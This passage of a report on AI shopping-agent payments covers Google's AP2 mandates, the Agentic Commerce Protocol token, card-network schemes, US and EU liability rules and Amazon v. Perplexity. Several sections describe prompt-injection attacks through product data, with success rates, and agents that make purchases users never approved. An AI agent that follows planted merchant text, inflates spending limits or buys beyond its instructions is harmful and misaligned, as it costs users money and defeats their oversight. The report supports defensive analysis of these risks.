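3. The screen shows the user the order. The user approves it, for example with a fingerprint, and the software signs both mandates.
4. The wallet checks the Payment Mandate and issues a payment token.
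5. The merchant checks that the Checkout Mandate matches the checkout it signed, then takes the payment.

Both mandates contain the same *hash*, a short code computed from the merchant's checkout. Changing an item or a price would change the code, so nobody can use the payment approval for a different cart.

According to AP2's documentation, an ordinary online checkout could often do the same job when the user is there to approve the final cart. The protocol adds more when the user is away. In that case the user signs "open" mandates in advance, which name the agent's cryptographic key and contain conditions instead of a finished cart. When the agent later finds a suitable cart, it signs "closed" mandates with that key and presents both sets. The merchant checks the cart against the conditions on items and merchants, and the wallet checks the payment against the conditions on amount and payee,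 so neither has to rely on the agent's claim that the user allowed the purchase.

Splitting the record in two also protects the user's bargaining position. The $120 ceiling is in the Payment Mandate, which the merchant doesn't need to see. A merchant who knew the ceiling might raise a $100 price to meet it. This protection is weaker when a merchant processes its own payments, which AP2 permits.

### Turning the shoe order into conditions

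The agent has to translate the user's sentence into conditions that software can check. AP2 has no fields for some of what the user said.

| The user's words | What AP2's standard conditions can check | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| "Running shoes" | Whether the item's ID is on a list the user approved | Whether the listed shoes are any good for running |
| "Under $120" | Whether the whole payment is within a ceiling | Whether the user meant the price with or without shipping |
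| "Size 42" | Only the item's ID, which may or may not identify a size | Whether this brand's 42 fits |
| "By Friday" | Only the date of payment | Whether the shoes arrive in time |

There is no condition for a category such as running shoes, so the agent has to search first and propose a list of acceptable products. Once the user approves the list, the merchant's software can reject anything that isn't on it, including extra items.

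Whether an advance approval covers the size depends on how the merchant assigns product IDs. If each size has its own ID, approving the ID also approves the size. In AP2's sample order, a sneaker's ID includes "womens_9_0", but its title in the advance approval is only "SuperShoe Limited Edition Gold". A user whose approval screen showed only titles could not tell that the agent had picked the wrong size.

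The "by Friday" deadline is the hardest part. A developer can define a new condition for delivery dates, but a merchant whose software doesn't recognize a condition must treat it as failed. This default is safe because the merchant cannot ignore the deadline, but few orders with the new condition would go through until many merchants had adopted it. Meanwhile, the agent could set the mandate to expire on Wednesday night, so that it at least cannot buy shoes too late to arrive by Friday.

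Even a delivery condition could check only the date the merchant promised. *From Product-Centred Retrieval to Experience-Led Commerce* (2026) notes that neither Google's protocol nor OpenAI and Stripe's specifies whether the product in the record matches what the customer receives. Stock can also run out after the user signs. *A Decision-Centered Reference Architecture for Trustworthy Agentic Commerce* (2026) therefore leaves the merchant to decide whether a valid mandate still fits current stock and policies.

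### When the total reaches $127

If the user is present, the signed record does not include the $120 limit. The mandates contain the final total of $127, and the user must notice that it is $7 over the limit. The user might read the screen and decide that $127 is fine, or might approve it out of habit, as many people do with repeated requests.

If the user is away and has signed a ceiling of $120, the wallet must refuse the payment, because the ceiling covers the total, including shipping. The agent can then look for a cheaper pair or ask the user for a new approval. This would frustrate someone who meant $120 for the shoes alone, but a refused order is easier to fix than an unwanted one. If the merchant or the wallet cannot tell whether the order meets a condition, it can return an error that brings the user back to approve the final cart.

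If the agent instead proposes a ceiling of $130 to leave room for shipping, and the user approves it without much thought, the same $127 payment passes every check.

The ceiling also limits each payment rather than the total, like Amazon's $20 password threshold. Suppose the user has approved three merchants, and a faulty agent orders a $119 pair from each with free shipping, for a total of $357. AP2 forbids this, but the wallet and the payment processor may reject overlapping orders without being required to, so preventing them depends partly on the agent's software. For repeat purchases, AP2 has a separate budget condition, under which the wallet keeps a running total and refuses any payment that would push it over the budget.

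Developers could also confuse the units. The documentation defines the ceiling in cents, so $120 is written as 12000, but its example budget, 1000.00, appears to be in dollars. A developer who entered 12000 for both could give an agent a total budget of $12,000.

### A token for one checkout

The Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and Stripe introduced in September 2025, has a narrower payment permission. When a user buys the shoes in ChatGPT, OpenAI sends the card details to the merchant's payment processor along with an "allowance". The protocol's *Delegate payment* gives a sample allowance that specifies a maximum amount, currency, merchant, checkout session and expiry time, and permits one use. The processor returns a token that works only within those limits.

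A merchant that receives a token for $127 cannot charge $200, charge again next month or pass the token to another shop. A thief can do very little with it. Apple's 15-minute window, by contrast, allowed unlimited charges.

But the token doesn't record that the user wanted to spend less than $120. If the checkout comes to $127 and OpenAI requests a token for that amount, the payment goes through. The token also doesn't list the shoes or the size, but refers to a checkout session on the merchant's system that does. The token therefore mainly limits the merchant, while AP2's advance mandate also limits the agent. A user who orders through ChatGPT has to catch the extra $7 on the approval screen.

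An unofficial copy of the Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegated Payment Spec* leaves refunds and chargebacks to the merchant and its payment processor, as with an ordinary card purchase.

### Mastercard's and Visa's agent schemes

The card networks have concentrated on identifying the agent. In 2025, Mastercard introduced Agent Pay, whose "Agentic Tokens" tie an AI agent to an individual user and protect the card details. Reiskind, McWaters and Vale (2026) describe the scheme for Mastercard in *Inside agentic commerce*, but mention no limits on amount, merchant or time. They list complete control over what an agent can buy as work still to be done.

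They also give an example of why that control matters. A user asks for blue pants in their size for under $50, and the agent, using the British meaning of "pants", orders underwear. A list of approved products would prevent this if the user looked at it, but a token tied to the right user or a $50 ceiling would not.

Mastercard and Google also developed Verifiable Intent, which produces proof of what a user authorized. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, classify it as a tool for settling disputes rather than preventing bad purchases.

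Visa launched its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025. According to Agentic Payment Research's *Protocol Deep Dive*, the protocol lets a merchant's server verify that a request comes from a genuine agent, whereas AP2 is meant to record what the user authorized. Verification helps a shop tell a customer's agent from a fraudster's bot, but it would not have helped Fowler, because Operator was a genuine agent acting for a real customer when it bought the eggs.

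The table compares the designs that set spending limits.

| | AP2, user present | AP2, user away | Agentic Commerce Protocol token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | Exact amount of one checkout | Ceiling for each payment, if the mandate includes one | Maximum for one charge |
| Total | Same as the amount | Optional budget for repeat purchases | Same as the amount, because the token works once |
| Merchant | The one that signed the checkout | Optional list | One |
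| Expiry | Optional | Recommended, and as short as the task allows | Set in the allowance |
| Revocation | No standard procedure | The agent's app should let users manage mandates, but there is no standard procedure | Not among the allowance's limits |
| Separate-channel approval | A screen without AI, possibly in the same app | The same screen, but only before the user leaves | Not part of the token |

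Revocation is a weak point for AP2 when the user is away. The FTC's order requires Google to tell people how to revoke permission for future in-app charges. AP2 recommends that the shopping agent offer a way to manage active mandates, so a user who no longer trusts the agent may have to cancel through an app from the company that runs it. A short expiry limits the damage. AP2's sample mandates last an hour, but an agent waiting for a price to drop would need a mandate that lasts much longer.

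AP2's trusted surface comes close to separate-channel approval, because the agent cannot press the approval button on it. But the surface may be part of the agent's own app on the user's phone, and a child who knows the phone's PIN might be able to approve an order there.

### How much of this is in use

Purchases like the shoe order, made while the user is absent, are still mostly hypothetical. When Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) analyzed AP2 version 0.2 in *Beyond the Mandate*, they found no complete public deployment, so they built their own. AP2's published samples simulate the payment companies, and its documentation describes purchases that users fully delegate to agents as coming "in the near future".

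Google's shopping services can operate without mandates because they use the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a standard for exchanging carts and orders, and AP2 is an optional extension to it. In the August 2026 version of UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, the extension applies only if both the merchant and the shopping platform support it. Google has handed AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group that standardized passkeys. The move may attract companies that would hesitate to depend on a Google project.

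The Agentic Commerce Protocol is closer to everyday use. OpenAI, Stripe and Meta maintain it, according to xpay's *ACP — Agentic Commerce Protocol*, which lists a stable version from April 2026. Other payment processors also support the design. Adyen's *Delegated payment spec* describes the same token limits, and Worldpay publishes instructions for creating the tokens. These documents show that payment processors can issue the tokens, but not how many purchases use them. OpenAI has reportedly moved away from the Instant Checkout feature in ChatGPT. Universal Commerce Protocol Blog's *Agent Payments Protocol* reports that Visa connected its own agent payments to ChatGPT in June 2026.

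### What a signature proves

A valid signature proves that a record was signed with a particular key and hasn't been changed since. It doesn't prove that the user read or understood the record, or that the record matches what they asked for.

The signing key may not be the user's. AP2 allows the user to sign with a digital credential, but it also allows the company that provides the agent to show the user an approval screen and then sign with its own key. A merchant that accepts the company's signature is trusting the company's statement that the user agreed.

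The gap between the request and the record is harder to close, because AP2 doesn't specify how an agent should turn a request into conditions. Aviv and colleagues demonstrated an attack on this gap, in a case similar to the shoe order. A user asks for a camera costing no more than $50. A malicious merchant claims in the product information that a $50 purchase may need up to $80 of "headroom" and that the payee will be determined at checkout. The agent accepts this and drafts a mandate with an $80 ceiling and no restriction on who receives the money.

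One part of the agent is supposed to block any proposal above the user's limit, but a recent change to its instructions has made it more lenient, and it gives no warning. The approval screen shows the $80 ceiling and describes it as headroom. The user approves, and the merchant charges $80 for the same camera. Every signature is valid, and nobody has hidden anything from the user.

The attack works only if several things go wrong, including the change to the agent's instructions. The proposed fixes are sensible. Ordinary software, rather than a language model, would compare the ceiling with the user's limit, and the approval screen would show the exact maximum and state plainly if any merchant could receive the money. But ordinary software can't reliably extract a limit from a conversation. The simplest solution might be a box where the user types "$120" and chooses whether that includes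 shipping.

### Hidden items and false claims

An attacker can also tamper with the cart. *The Invisible Death of Customer Loyalty*, an article from Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 security team, describes a hypothetical case that the team devised with help from language models. An agent looking for discounts visits a website where hidden text causes it to add a $100 gift card for the attacker to the user's order. The user may approve the order if the approval screen shows only a total and the agent explains the extra charge as taxes and fees.

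In the shoe order, the gift card would raise the total from $127 to $227. If the user were away, a $120 ceiling would stop that. A $25 gift card added to a $90 pair of shoes would fit under the ceiling, but AP2's list of approved items would still block it. If the user is present, there may be no conditions to check, so protection depends largely on whether the screen lists every item. AP2 requires the trusted surface to display the contents of the mandates, which should reveal the gift card. Even so, the 48 threats that Aviv and colleagues identified include a mismatch between the summary on the screen and the signed details.

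*Whispers of Wealth* (2026) describes an early test of similar attacks on a working shopping system, built on AP2, that handled a request for basketball shoes. Text planted in product data influenced the rankings, and in a separate attack, a malicious user's prompts led the system to expose other users' data. The test was small, with ten trials of a single task and no comparison group.

Louck and colleagues ran a much larger study on the sample agents that come with AP2 version 0.2. They put misleading text in product descriptions and tried three attacks:

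- An instruction to look up another customer's payment method worked in 90% of 50 trials.
- Instructions to alter the cart, for example by adding an item or raising a price, worked in 56% of 50 trials.
- A false factual claim that led the agent to recommend a more expensive product worked in 73.3% of 90 trials, on a newer model.

These rates show what a persistent attacker could achieve, since the researchers reworded the first two attacks over three rounds to make them more effective. They also used the sample agent for users who are present, which sets no spending conditions. This fits AP2's design, because the user is supposed to check the final cart.

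The researchers then used recorded results from 27 AI model versions to measure how much two of AP2's conditions would have helped. A list of permitted payees blocked all 634 attempts to redirect the money. A ceiling at the displayed price blocked all 534 inflated prices, but it let through all 597 carts with an added item because the attacker kept the total unchanged. The researchers did not test AP2's list of approved items, which should catch added items.

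The false claims are more worrying because every detail in the resulting cart can still be correct. Suppose a shop sells two suitable pairs of shoes, one for $85 and one for $118, and falsely describes the cheaper pair as discontinued and the other as its replacement. The agent chooses the $118 pair. No check fails, because the pair is a real product at its listed price and below the user's spending limit.

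The claims succeeded on all 17 Google models in the study, at rates from 23.3% to 73.3%. They succeeded in only 1.2% of trials with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which tended to check the claim or refuse to rely on it. Google's consumer assistant rejected the strongest version in all eight trials when the researchers pasted it into the chat, but followed it in all 12 trials when it came from a web page the assistant had retrieved. The second result matters more for shopping agents, which get most of their product information from web pages and merchants' systems.

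### Google's response and the proposed fix

Google had anticipated such attacks. AP2's security guidance assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, treats every agent as a potential attacker, and relies on the mandate's conditions to keep the worst outcome "strictly bounded". This is reasonable for an absent user who has approved specific products, merchants and a ceiling, since the agent can waste at most $120 on one order. It protects the user much less if the mandate has a high ceiling or leaves out the merchant.

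According to Louck and colleagues, Google accepted their report about other customers' payment methods as a moderate-severity bug and assigned an engineer to it. The fix was still in progress when they wrote, and Google was reviewing their findings about false claims separately.

The researchers propose that AP2 compare each cart with the product listing the agent saw, and reject any item or price that differs. In their tests, this blocked the altered carts without rejecting any legitimate ones. This check cannot detect false claims, so they also propose asking the user to confirm whenever the agent picks something more expensive than the cheapest match.

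That rule flagged all 68 successful attacks they checked. It also interrupted all 16 legitimate requests for a more expensive product when the user had given no budget, but none of the eight when the user had given one. However, a stated budget also removes the warning in the shoe example, because the $118 pair is within the $120 limit. The user would lose up to $33 compared with the $85 pair and might never find out.

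### A record without a remedy

Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, objects that AP2 can document a disputed purchase without helping the buyer get any money back. The protocol doesn't determine who bears the loss, which depends on payment law and the card networks' rules. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* also doesn't specify how to resolve disputes, how long the parties must keep the records or how a customer can obtain them.

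Google presents AP2 as a source of evidence for those who decide disputes. Better evidence would have helped in the Amazon case, where the FTC could only estimate the share of charges that were unauthorized. A signed mandate would settle some disputes immediately. If the user set a ceiling of $120 and the merchant charged $127, the mandate would show that the charge exceeded the permission.

A signed mandate could also count against the buyer. According to UCP's documentation, the Checkout Mandate is meant to protect the business, and under AP2, merchants are expected to use it as evidence in disputes. In the camera demonstration, the user asked for a camera at no more than $50 but approved an $80 ceiling, so the signed record supports the merchant. The user's best evidence is the original request, which AP2 doesn't require anyone to keep. Luitel recommends that the agent's provider keep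 the user's original words alongside the conditions so that an investigator can compare them.

In Luitel's example, a user tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it, and the agent orders it anyway. If the shop required a mandate, the purchase would fail, because the user never signed one. But many shops accept any order from a logged-in account with a saved card. Operator bought Fowler's eggs that way, and AP2 would not have stopped the purchase unless Instacart had recognized the agent and required a mandate.

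AP2 also sets no minimum period for keeping a mandate, so the merchant could delete it while the buyer still has time to dispute the charge.

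## Who pays when an agent exceeds its instructions

An account holder may be able to use a mandate to show that an agent overspent, but will recover the money only if some rule makes another party pay. In the US, debit cards and credit cards are covered by separate federal rules, based on laws that are about fifty years old. Under both, liability depends on whether a charge was "unauthorized", and both address the case of a relative or colleague who borrows a card and spends too much. It is hard to decide whether an AI agent is in the same position as that borrower.

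### Debit cards and Regulation E

Regulation E covers electronic transfers from a consumer's bank account, including debit card purchases. Under the definition quoted in Bankers Compliance's *Electronic Fund Transfers*, a transfer is unauthorized if it meets three conditions:

1. Someone other than the consumer initiated it.
2. That person had no actual authority to do so.
3. The consumer received no benefit from it.

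An agent told to stay under $120 has no actual authority to pay $127, but the definition excludes transfers by a person to whom the consumer "furnished" the means of access to the account, unless the consumer has told the bank that this person's transfers are no longer authorized. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, the consumer is "fully liable" if a family member or co-worker exceeds the authority the consumer gave them. Someone who lends a brother a debit card for $20 of groceries therefore has no claim against the bank if the brother buys a $900 television.

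The exclusion refers to a person, and software isn't one, but that may not help the user. If the agent is only a tool, then the consumer initiated the transfer, and the first condition isn't met. If the company that runs the agent initiated the transfer, that company counts as a person, and the bank can argue that the consumer gave the company access.

The user's better argument is that what they handed over was not a means of access to a bank account. Fowler gave Operator his Instacart login, and Instacart already had his card. The login could start a card payment, but only at Instacart, so it is debatable whether it counts as a means of access. The CFPB's examples are debit cards, PINs and telephone codes, which don't settle the question. The same question arises when an agent pays through a wallet without seeing the card details.

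The third condition is hard to meet for anyone who keeps the goods. Fowler received the eggs, so a bank could argue that he benefited even if he never approved the order.

The notice also has to reach the bank. Switching off an agent in its own app notifies the agent's provider, but the bank may not know and could hold the user responsible for a later charge.

### Credit cards and Regulation Z

CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions* defines unauthorized use of a credit card as use by someone who lacks "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and from which the cardholder receives no benefit. State law determines whether the person had that authority.

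If an office manager gives an assistant the company card and tells them to buy printer paper, the assistant has actual authority to buy it. The assistant probably also has implied authority to pay for delivery, since ordering paper usually involves it. Apparent authority depends on what the manager has led the shop to believe. If the manager has paid for the assistant's equipment purchases for years, the shop may be able to insist on payment for a printer, even if the manager had privately told the assistant not to buy one.

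Apparent authority is a particular problem with AI agents because a shop sees a customer's account, a valid login and a saved card, but not the conversation in which the user asked the agent only to find something. The credit card definition is harsher on cardholders here than the debit card one, which mentions only actual authority. But the commentary reaches much the same result for both, that a cardholder who gives someone a card is liable when that person overspends, until the cardholder notifies the card issuer.

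Credit cards are safer than debit cards once a charge counts as unauthorized. The credit cardholder owes at most $50, and nothing if a person without authority ordered online using only the details printed on the card. A debit card customer who reports unauthorized use late can face unlimited losses, according to America's Credit Unions' *Back to Basics*. Credit cardholders can also report unauthorized use by phone, and their protection doesn't depend on the written notice and 60-day deadline required for billing disputes.

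An issuer must conduct a reasonable investigation before making a cardholder pay a disputed charge. The CFPB suggests comparing the purchase with the cardholder's usual spending and usual shops, and checking where the goods were sent. These checks are good at detecting theft, but an agent's unwanted order will often pass them because it comes from a familiar shop and goes to the cardholder's home. Facebook's staff had the same trouble with children's purchases, which looked legitimate.

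Credit card holders can also dispute charges for goods that they did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, an analysis by the US law firm Goodwin, says this makes it easier for them to back out of an agent's purchase. In practice the merchant would bear the loss, even if it had shipped exactly what the agent ordered. Goodwin expects that some customers who merely dislike the agent's choice will describe it as a delivery problem.

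### Contracts made by software

Card rules determine whether a bank must give the money back, while contract law determines whether the user owed the shop anything in the first place. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, a model law that every state except New York has adopted, allows "electronic agents" to form a contract even if no human knew about or reviewed the terms. A user therefore can't get out of an order merely because no person saw it.

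The act has no specific rule for an electronic agent that disobeys its user. Its drafters were thinking of programs that follow fixed instructions, and in their commentary they treat such a program as a tool whose user is responsible for the results. They also anticipated that artificial intelligence might produce agents able to act autonomously, and left it to the courts to adapt the definition of "electronic agent".

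The act does let people cancel some mistaken transactions. For example, a shopper who types 11 instead of 1 on a website can cancel the order if the site gave no chance to prevent or correct the error. The shopper must promptly notify the seller, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and not have used or benefited from them. A seller cannot remove this right in its terms and conditions.

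That rule fits a Fortnite player who pressed the wrong button much better than it fits Fowler. It covers an error that an *individual* makes when dealing with someone else's electronic agent, but Fowler's own agent made the error. Instacart could also argue that its checkout page gave an opportunity to correct the order, although only Operator was looking at it. A court could decide that an opportunity no human could use doesn't count, but that isn't stated in the text.

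### Three disputed purchases

Who pays depends heavily on the kind of mistake, as the three purchases below show. The outcomes given are likely under US law, assuming the user deliberately gave the agent a way to pay.

| What happened | Debit card | Credit card | Claim against the agent's provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent paid $127 despite a $120 limit | User probably liable | User probably liable, unless a dispute over the goods succeeds | Fairly strong if the user can prove the limit |
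| The agent booked a flight with an impossible connection | User liable | User probably liable | Uncertain |
| Planted text made the agent pay a thief | Uncertain | Better chance of a refund | Uncertain |

If an agent pays $127 for something when the user set a limit of $120, the bank can rely on the rule about people who exceed their authority, so the user has a better claim against the company that provides the agent. Goodwin says a platform that lets users select their criteria should be expected to follow them unless the system malfunctions. The signed mandate or the original request could prove the limit, but it is less clear how much the user can recover. The user might say they would have bought nothing at $127 and ask for the full amount back, while the provider might offer only the extra $7.

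Visa requires providers of agent payments to register, verify the user's instruction, enforce controls that match it, and keep records. Goodwin notes that following these network rules doesn't protect a provider from customers' claims that the agent exceeded its authority.

Goodwin gives the example of a ticket that meets every condition the user set but leaves the passenger one hour between flights to clear customs and recheck their bags. The user could argue that any request for a ticket includes an unspoken condition that a passenger can use it. A human travel agent who ignored that would look careless. The provider can reply that nobody can list every such condition in advance, and that the user could have asked for a longer connection.

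A mandate would count against the user here, because it would record that the agent met every stated condition. It would count against them even more if they had approved a screen showing both flight times. The airline has done nothing wrong if it flies both legs as advertised. The user's quickest remedy may be a US rule that requires airlines to either hold a fare or allow free cancellation for 24 hours on bookings made directly with them at least a week before departure. That helps only if the user reads the itinerary within that time.

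If planted text gets an agent to reveal a card number and a thief then uses it, the charge looks like ordinary fraud. A payment is harder to classify when the planted text gets the agent to pay the thief directly. According to the CFPB, unauthorized debit transfers include those made by a person who obtained the means of access "from the consumer through fraud or robbery". In this case the thief never obtained the means of access, because the agent made the payment using access the user had given it.

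The equivalent comment on credit cards is broader. It covers a person who obtained the card "or otherwise initiated the transaction" by fraud. A credit card holder could therefore make an argument that a debit card holder may lack, that the thief initiated the payment by manipulating the agent, much as someone might by forging a letter from the boss. The issuer would say that the agent initiated it.

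Neither comment helps much when the attacker misleads the agent about a real product. In the example of the two pairs of shoes, the shop charged the listed price of $118 and delivered the shoes the agent ordered. The user's complaint is that the shop lied about the $85 pair, which is a claim against the shop for deception.

### Whether the provider should pay

Goodwin calls the allocation of losses between users and banks "largely settled". On this account, users must accept any charges that result from sharing a login or card details, whether with a person or an AI agent, unless they have told the bank to stop or the bank has failed to follow its own security procedures. That may be the most likely result, but it extrapolates from rules about people. Judges have hardly considered AI agents, and the facts about logins and wallets could still affect who pays.

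Lawyers disagree more about whether the user or the agent's provider should pay. Goodwin thinks courts will have to decide case by case, looking at what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that a New York enforcement attorney said in November that AI providers should bear the losses when their software exceeds its instructions.

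Much of the disagreement is over whether to compare the agent to a tool or to a hired representative. If it is a tool, the person using it is normally responsible for the result. If it is like a representative, the user can object that it broke its instructions, but the software can't pay, so someone else must. The provider is the obvious candidate, because it trained or configured the agent and can see how often it makes the same mistake. Epic was in a similar position, since it received a million complaints while each player saw only a few bad charges.

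A provider that had to refund every regretted purchase would probably ask for approval constantly, because it can't know what "nothing too expensive" means to each household. Users would then get more of the requests that people tend to approve without reading. A rule that providers pay when an agent breaks an explicit limit or skips a required confirmation would avoid most of these requests. It would cover Fowler's eggs and the $127 shoes but leave the flight in dispute.

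Businesses have less protection than consumers against unauthorized bank payments. Goodwin explains that if a bank and a business customer agree on a commercially reasonable security procedure, and the bank follows it in good faith, a payment order generally binds the customer even if nobody authorized it. A company that lets an agent send wire transfers needs limits that the bank will enforce.

### Strong authentication in the EU and the UK

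European law focuses more on how the account holder approved the particular payment. The EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) treats a payment as authorized only if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with the bank. The UK adopted the same basic rules in its Payment Services Regulations 2017 and kept them after leaving the EU.

For many online payments, banks must use *strong customer authentication*, which means checking at least two of three things: something the payer knows (such as a password), something the payer has (such as a phone), and something the payer is (such as a fingerprint). Banks must also tie the approval to the exact amount and payee, so it can't be reused for a different charge. When the bank requests approval through its app on a phone the agent can't control, this is separate-channel approval.

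Under such a system, Fowler might have had to approve the $31.43 on his phone first, instead of getting a notification afterwards. But banks may skip the check for some payments of up to €30 and for others they judge to be low risk.

The rules are awkward when the user is away, because an instruction like "running shoes under €120" doesn't yet specify an exact amount or payee. The user can instead authenticate an arrangement with a shop in advance, and the shop then collects the payment. Under PSD2, the payer can ask the bank for a refund of such a payment within eight weeks if the authorization didn't state an exact amount and the charge was more than they could reasonably have expected. This might help someone charged €180 under a vague permission, but not someone who paid the expected price for a useless flight.

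When a payer denies authorizing a payment, a record that their card or login was used is not necessarily enough to prove that they consented. The bank must normally refund an unauthorized payment by the end of the next business day, though the payer may have to cover up to €50, or £35 in the UK, if their card was lost or stolen. If the bank skipped legally required strong authentication, the payer owes nothing unless they committed fraud. But a grossly negligent payer can lose the whole amount, and a bank might argue that a payer was grossly negligent if they gave an agent their banking password and one-time codes.

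A European user whose agent exceeded a price limit could therefore have a better claim against the bank than an American user. They lose that advantage if the bank asked them to approve the €127 payment and they did, even if only out of habit.

Since October 2024, the UK has also required banks to reimburse many people who were tricked into making a bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The scheme doesn't cover card payments. It was designed for people whom a fraudster had deceived, so it's unclear whether it would cover someone whose agent was deceived.

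The EU is replacing much of PSD2 with a new Payment Services Regulation, which would make banks refund customers when a fraudster impersonates the bank. The European Parliament and member states reached a provisional deal on it in November 2025, but the transition period is long, so the existing rules still govern purchases in late 2026. The UK government has said it wants the Financial Conduct Authority to replace the detailed strong-authentication requirements with more flexible rules. That could make agent payments easier, but it could also remove the exact-amount approval that now protects users.

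### Protection that goes beyond the law

Card issuers can promise cardholders more protection than the law requires. Under Regulation Z, if a cardholder agreement sets a lower liability for unauthorized use than the regulation does, the lower amount applies. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?*, published in November 2026, describes American Express as the only credit card provider offering protection against incorrect purchases by AI.

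The value of such a promise depends on its conditions. If it covered only agents registered with the issuer, for instance, it would not protect a customer whose unregistered agent used a card saved at a shop. The terms also have to define an incorrect purchase. An extra carton of eggs is easy to identify as a mistake if the user kept the shopping list, but a badly chosen pair of shoes is not.

Other banks have mostly issued warnings. According to KSL's *Your AI can shop for you*, Bank of America, Capital One, ING and others have told consumers to be careful about the permissions they give shopping assistants, and say that customers may have to pay for charges that result from an authorized agent's misunderstanding. That position favors the banks, but it also matches the commentary on human agents who exceed their authority.

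Kiplinger also passes on advice to give the agent a separate checking account with a limited balance. A debit account has weaker dispute rights than a credit card, but if it contains $200 and has no overdraft or link to savings, the agent can't spend $2,000 from it. The balance limits the user's loss even if they later lose a dispute over whether the purchase was authorized.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

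An online store can refuse access to an agent even when a user has clearly authorized it to shop there. Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company, in November 2025 over Comet, a web browser with an optional shopping assistant. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its agents out of the store. Perplexity declined to have the assistant identify itself in a way that would have let Amazon block it.

Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026, a district judge temporarily barred the assistant from customers' password-protected accounts. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the judge found that Amazon was likely to win because it had not authorized the access, whether or not its customers had.

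An appeals court lifted the ban on August 4. Writing for the court in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, Smith (2026) explained that Comet runs on the user's own computer. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions, but those servers never contact Amazon's. The court therefore reasoned that the user "accesses" Amazon with the assistant's help, and that the assistant can't break the law because the statute applies to people and the assistant is a tool. The court also worried that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary users to criminal liability for helping Perplexity gain access.

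In the decision, Smith left open whether Perplexity could be liable under other laws for what its assistant does, and noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) advises AI companies to avoid direct connections between their own computers and the sites their tools use. That could matter for Muse, which runs on a cloud computer rather than the customer's own.

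On September 10, the appeals court rejected another attempt by Amazon to block Perplexity (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then changed its approach and, on September 21, filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. It had also just begun blocking Muse, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the agent's options. According to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026), both moves rely on contract law instead of hacking law.

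Customers who sent Muse to Amazon saw a message saying that an unauthorized agent violated conditions "to which our customers have agreed". Customers' permission is much less useful because they have also promised Amazon not to use such an agent. Amazon also objects that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that passwords are kept in secure storage and that Muse can't see them.

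Amazon has a commercial reason to keep rivals' agents out, since it sells its own and sends Buy for Me to other retailers' sites. But its demand that agents identify themselves also benefits account holders. A shop that can't tell an agent from its user has no reason to ask for a mandate, or to send the user a separate request before charging them. If shops block every agent that identifies itself, though, providers have a reason to keep their agents disguised.

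A bank could also use the court's description of the assistant as a tool against a customer in a payment dispute. It might argue that if the user accesses Amazon, the user also places the order. The ruling doesn't decide that question, because it concerns only the meaning of "access" in two computer-crime laws.
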